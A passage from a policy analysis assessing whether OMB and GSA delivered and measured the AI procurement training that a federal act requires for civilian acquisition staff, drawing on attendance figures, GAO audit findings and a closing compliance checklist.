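Guided sessions can also let employees practice with the tool, whereas GSA's 2024 lectures had no assignments. A contracting officer who has seen a chatbot cite a nonexistent regulation will probably remember it longer than a lecture on reliability. The Act encourages this kind of interactive learning with outside experts, but private-sector experts are only one of the groups it mentions, so it gives little support to a program that relies on sellers alone.

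Buyers can also practice without relying on a seller. When GSA launched its USAi platform in August 2025, agencies could use it to test models from several companies at no cost. This suits buyers better than a session on one product because they can give rival models the same task and compare the answers. However, GSA now charges a platform fee and passes on the usage costs.

In January 2025, before OneGov, GSA reached an agreement with Microsoft and promised guides and training sessions to help contracting officers apply the new terms. This suggests a reasonable division of labor, in which the company teaches staff to use the tool and GSA teaches them how to buy it and hold the company to the contract. Vendor training is a useful supplement to GSA's training but a poor substitute for it, and GSA has offered little since 2024.

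### Whether vendor courses count toward the Act

No public document shows OMB or GSA counting vendor courses toward the Act's requirements. GSA's announcements of the OpenAI and Anthropic deals link them to the two OMB memoranda and the administration's AI Action Plan, but do not mention the Act.

GSA has also held briefings on the offers. On April 28, 2026, it held a one-hour session for buyers on xAI's offer, with half the time for questions. GSA billed the session as a "technical deep-dive", but its *OneGov Limited Time Offers* (2026) page also calls it "strictly informational". The session carried no continuous learning points, nor did GSA's briefing that month on Box, which sells file storage and document software. GSA did award points for its security sessions with NIST and OWASP, so it probably regards the briefings as market information rather than training.

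OMB could still try to count the companies' courses, because the Act lets the Director "otherwise provide" a program that others have built. It would have to show that the courses together covered all six topics, including discrimination and privacy, and find a way to measure how many of the covered workforce took part. The companies presumably hold the sign-up records for their courses, and GSA's announcements include no requirement to share them.

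## How to judge whether federal buyers have been trained

An assessor could measure whether OMB and GSA offered training, how many of the intended people it reached, what those people learned, and whether agencies now buy AI better. The Act only requires offering training and counting participants, although the training is meant to teach people and improve purchases.

There is good evidence that OMB and GSA offered training through the 2023 and 2024 lecture series, and weaker evidence that they offered it in 2025 and 2026. GSA described the 2024 series as fulfilling the Act. There is much less evidence on the other three questions.

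### How many people the courses reached

In September 2024, with the second series under way, GSA reported more than 12,000 registrants, 41% more than the year before. That implies about 8,500 in 2023. By the end of the series, more than 14,000 people from nearly 200 government organizations had registered.

Many people who register for free webinars never attend. The only attendance figures are for 2023, when 4,842 federal employees attended at least one of Stanford's six lectures, according to GSA's *Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2023*. That is about 57% of the implied number of registrants. At the same rate, about 8,000 people would have attended in 2024, but that year's series was much longer, so its rate could have been quite different.

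Most of the 2023 attendees heard only part of the program. GSA counted 13,598 attendances across the six lectures, or 2.8 per person, and 69% of attendees came to two or more. About 1,500 people therefore came once, which leaves roughly 12,100 attendances for the other 3,340. Counting two lectures for each of them uses 6,680 attendances and leaves about 5,400. Each person needs four more to reach six, so at most about 1,350 people, or 28% of attendees, attended the whole series. Each lecture roughly matched one of the Act's topics, so no more than that share can have heard the full syllabus live.

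The count may also miss some people. One attendee told GSA that their team had held a "watch party", where several viewers could have shared a single login.

Stanford HAI reported that more than 3,500 government employees enrolled in its 2024 course and called this a record, but GSA had counted more attendees than that at Stanford's lectures the year before. The two organizations must have counted differently, and neither explained its method.

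GSA's *Community of Practice* page reports that the network has more than 12,000 members from over 100 federal, state and local agencies. This number is easy to confuse with the earlier figures. GSA automatically enrolls people when they register for an event, so a member may only have signed up for one webinar.

### What share of the workforce that is

In the October 2025 Nextgov article *What federal buyers need to succeed with AI-enabled procurement*, Timothy Cooke, who runs a company that trains federal buyers, compared the 12,000 registrants with the size of the acquisition workforce. He put that workforce at about 162,000 people in the Defense Department and 48,000 in civilian agencies. None of the calculations his figures allow gives the true coverage rate.

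| Calculation | Result | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 registrants in September 2024 ÷ 210,000 defense and civilian staff | 6% | The Act excludes the Defense Department, which employs about three-quarters of these people |
| 14,000 final registrants ÷ 48,000 civilian staff | 29% | Registrants included military personnel and people outside acquisition, and some never attended |
| 4,842 attendees in 2023 ÷ 48,000 civilian staff | 10% | Attendees also included people outside the covered workforce |

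The 6% figure probably understates registration because its total includes so many defense staff. The 29% figure is too high, perhaps by a lot. According to Stanford HAI, GSA had also opened the 2024 training to state and local employees, whom the Act does not cover.

The 10% figure is more useful because it is an upper limit. Even if everyone who attended in 2023 had been a civilian acquisition employee, the lectures would have reached only about a tenth of that workforce live, not counting any watch parties. The same calculation gives about 17% for 2024, but it relies on a guess that 57% of registrants attended. The real shares were probably well below these limits, since GSA had invited all federal employees.

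The size of the workforce is uncertain too. The Act's definition includes engineers, testers and logisticians, many of whom may not be in Cooke's 48,000. A narrower definition gives a very different number. The White House's *Building our Best* (2024) refers to more than 40,000 contracting professionals, apparently including defense staff. Officials can also change the total by reclassifying people. According to Tillipman and Schooner's *Institutional Amnesia And The Neglect Of The Federal Acquisition Workforce*, OMB's procurement policy office classed lawyers and finance employees as acquisition personnel in 2005, which masked a shortage of buyers.

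Staff cuts also make it harder to estimate the share of buyers who have been trained. FedScoop reported that GSA's own acquisition workforce shrank by 30% in a year. Dividing the 2024 registrations by a smaller workforce would give a higher percentage, even though some of the people who took the training have presumably left.

The true coverage rate for a year would be the share of people in the covered workforce who completed training on all six topics. Neither the number of people who did so nor the size of the covered workforce is public.

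GSA and the Federal Acquisition Institute could probably calculate part of it. The Institute has run a single learning and workforce management system since June 2021, and the law makes it responsible for collecting data on the acquisition workforce, according to its annual report for that year. Matching its records with the account emails that GSA collected in 2024 would show how many account holders attended each session, but would miss engineers and testers without accounts. GSA also knew that 32% of the 2023 attendees held leadership roles, so it must have collected some information about people's jobs, but it published no breakdown by acquisition role.

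Neither OMB nor GSA appears to have published completion figures for the training, and GSA's inspector general does not appear to have published an audit of it. The inspector general planned to examine whether OneGov's savings are measured accurately, according to MeriTalk's report on the fiscal year 2026 audit priorities. That audit could test GSA's claims about the price of AI tools, but it would not test whether buyers understand the tools.

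### Cooke's criticism and the case against it

Cooke concluded that there was "little evidence as yet" that any significant portion of the acquisition workforce receives AI training. His company, ASI Government, sells a 12-module online course called BuyAI and would gain if agencies decided that the free training was not enough. He also wrote incorrectly that the mandate to train acquisition staff was five years old, when Biden had signed the Act three years earlier.

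But Cooke's claim was about evidence, and GSA has published nothing that refutes it. The 10% ceiling for 2023 supports his claim, at least for the live lectures.

Live attendance may be the wrong test, because federal employees could also take the course later. Registration was free and open to all of them, and GSA turned the 2024 sessions into e-learning modules and offered them through USA Learning, a federal training service. It also planned to let agencies load the modules into their own learning systems. Recordings from both years carried learning points. A cost estimator who joined the government in 2025 could therefore have taken the course without appearing in any of the figures above.

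This reply shows that the training was available, which is most of what the Act demands, but not that many people used it. GSA has not published how many people finished a module, although learning systems normally record this automatically. If thousands of civilian buyers had completed the modules, GSA could easily answer Cooke by saying so. But the lack of a published number is only weak evidence that few did, because agencies often don't publish figures unless they are required to.

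### What participants learned

GSA reported average satisfaction of 83% in 2023 and 92% in 2024. These are good ratings for technical lectures, and the improvement suggests that the separate tracks suited people better. GSA did not publish the survey questions or the response rate with either figure. People who leave a webinar early are less likely to rate it, so the averages may be too high.

Satisfaction is also a poor guide to learning. One participant in the 2024 series told GSA, "The presenter was terrific," but that doesn't show whether the participant could now spot a missing data clause. Learning points have a similar weakness, because GSA awarded them for staying to the end of a session. Neither series has public test results.

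A test would not have to be expensive. GSA could ask the same ten questions, including some about a sample contract, before and after a course and again a few months later. The Federal Acquisition Institute already launched two mobile apps with quizzes for contracting staff and program managers in fiscal year 2021. The law also requires the institute to evaluate how effective acquisition training is.

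The lack of data on training results is an old problem in federal procurement. Tillipman, who helped lead the 2024 acquisition track, and Schooner cite a 2013 report whose title refers to agencies' "limited insight into costs and benefits" of training their acquisition staff. So the AI courses may be no worse documented than much of the other training federal buyers take.

### Whether agencies buy AI better

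The best public evidence on purchases comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, published in April 2026, examines 13 AI purchases in depth: four each at the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security, three at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and two at GSA. GAO's auditors analyzed 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed officials at these four agencies and the Commerce Department. They chose the purchases for variety, so the sample cannot show how common any problem is across the government.

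Officials at all five agencies said they had too little access to technical experts such as data scientists and software engineers. At VA, staff buying a system to help assess veterans' benefits claims struggled to set criteria for choosing a vendor because they lacked technical expertise. The defense team behind Maven, which uses AI to find potential targets in imagery, held a two-day meeting on data rights with its lawyers and contracting staff, but still wanted more training on intellectual property clauses afterward.

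Two purchases by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) show what can go wrong. One team bought an AI system that estimated disaster damage from aerial images, but could not share the results with other federal and state partners because it had not obtained the necessary data rights. A course on AI contracts might have prevented that. Another team used an existing contract to meet a deadline and could not require the vendor to test the product after the award. Training would probably have helped less there, since the team accepted narrower terms to move quickly.

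Officials from all the selected agencies told GAO that they had to figure out how to buy AI on their own. This is the most damaging finding for the training program, because GAO began its audit in October 2024, when GSA's second series was nearly over. If the lectures had given these teams what they needed, the officials probably would not have said this.

However, GAO did not test the courses or report which officials had attended them. Many of the contracts predate the first lecture, and four of the 13 purchases were by the Defense Department, which the Act excludes. The shortage of experts is also partly a hiring problem, which a few hours of lectures cannot fix, though they can help a contracting officer ask a data scientist better questions. Cooke argued for placing knowledgeable people inside purchasing teams, and GAO's interviews support that idea more than they support further webinars.

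Better purchases would not prove that the training worked either, because buyers can also learn from experience. Maven's team wrote stricter requirements into later contracts after its early ones lacked those it needed to hold vendors accountable. To credit the courses with an improvement, an assessor would have to compare purchases by buyers who took the courses with similar purchases by buyers who did not.

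Agencies do not keep good enough records for that. GAO found that none of the four agencies whose purchases it examined systematically collected lessons from buying AI. VA, for example, dropped a tool that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts, because the improvement was too small to justify the cost. Officials wrote down no lessons, although VA had several other AI purchases related to suicide prevention. GAO recommended that all four agencies require their staff to collect and share such lessons, and all four agreed. GAO's web page for the study lists the four recommendations as open.

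### A compliance checklist

No official body appears to have published a judgment on whether OMB has complied with the Act. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (September 2025) catalogs 94 government-wide AI requirements, including the duties to provide the training, update it, and have a way to measure participation and take in feedback. GAO listed these duties as current, so they remained in force after the change of administration, but it did not assess whether OMB had met them. OMB declined to meet the auditors and did not respond to their request for comments.

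In the table below, "met" means public evidence is enough to show compliance. "Not shown" means public sources do not establish compliance, but this does not prove a breach. "Unknown" means the answer depends on internal records.

| Duty | Status in December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First program by October 2023 | **Met** | Stanford's six lectures finished in September 2023 |
| Program in 2024 | **Met** | GSA ran 21 sessions in three tracks |
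| Program in 2025 | **Not shown** | Recordings and modules were available, but GSA's public listings show no new series |
| Program in 2026 | **Not shown** | GSA held separate events, none of which covered all six topics according to its descriptions |
| Update by October 2025 | **Met**, if the 2024 series counts | GSA described the 2024 sessions as new, but the government later replaced some of the rules they taught |
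| A means to measure the covered workforce's participation | **Unknown** | GSA counted registrants and attendees, but has not shown that it can separate covered staff from everyone else |
| A means to receive feedback | **Met** for the two lecture series | GSA collected satisfaction ratings and comments |
| A means to consider feedback and improve the training | **Not shown** | GSA expanded the series in 2024, but has not published how participants' comments affected it |
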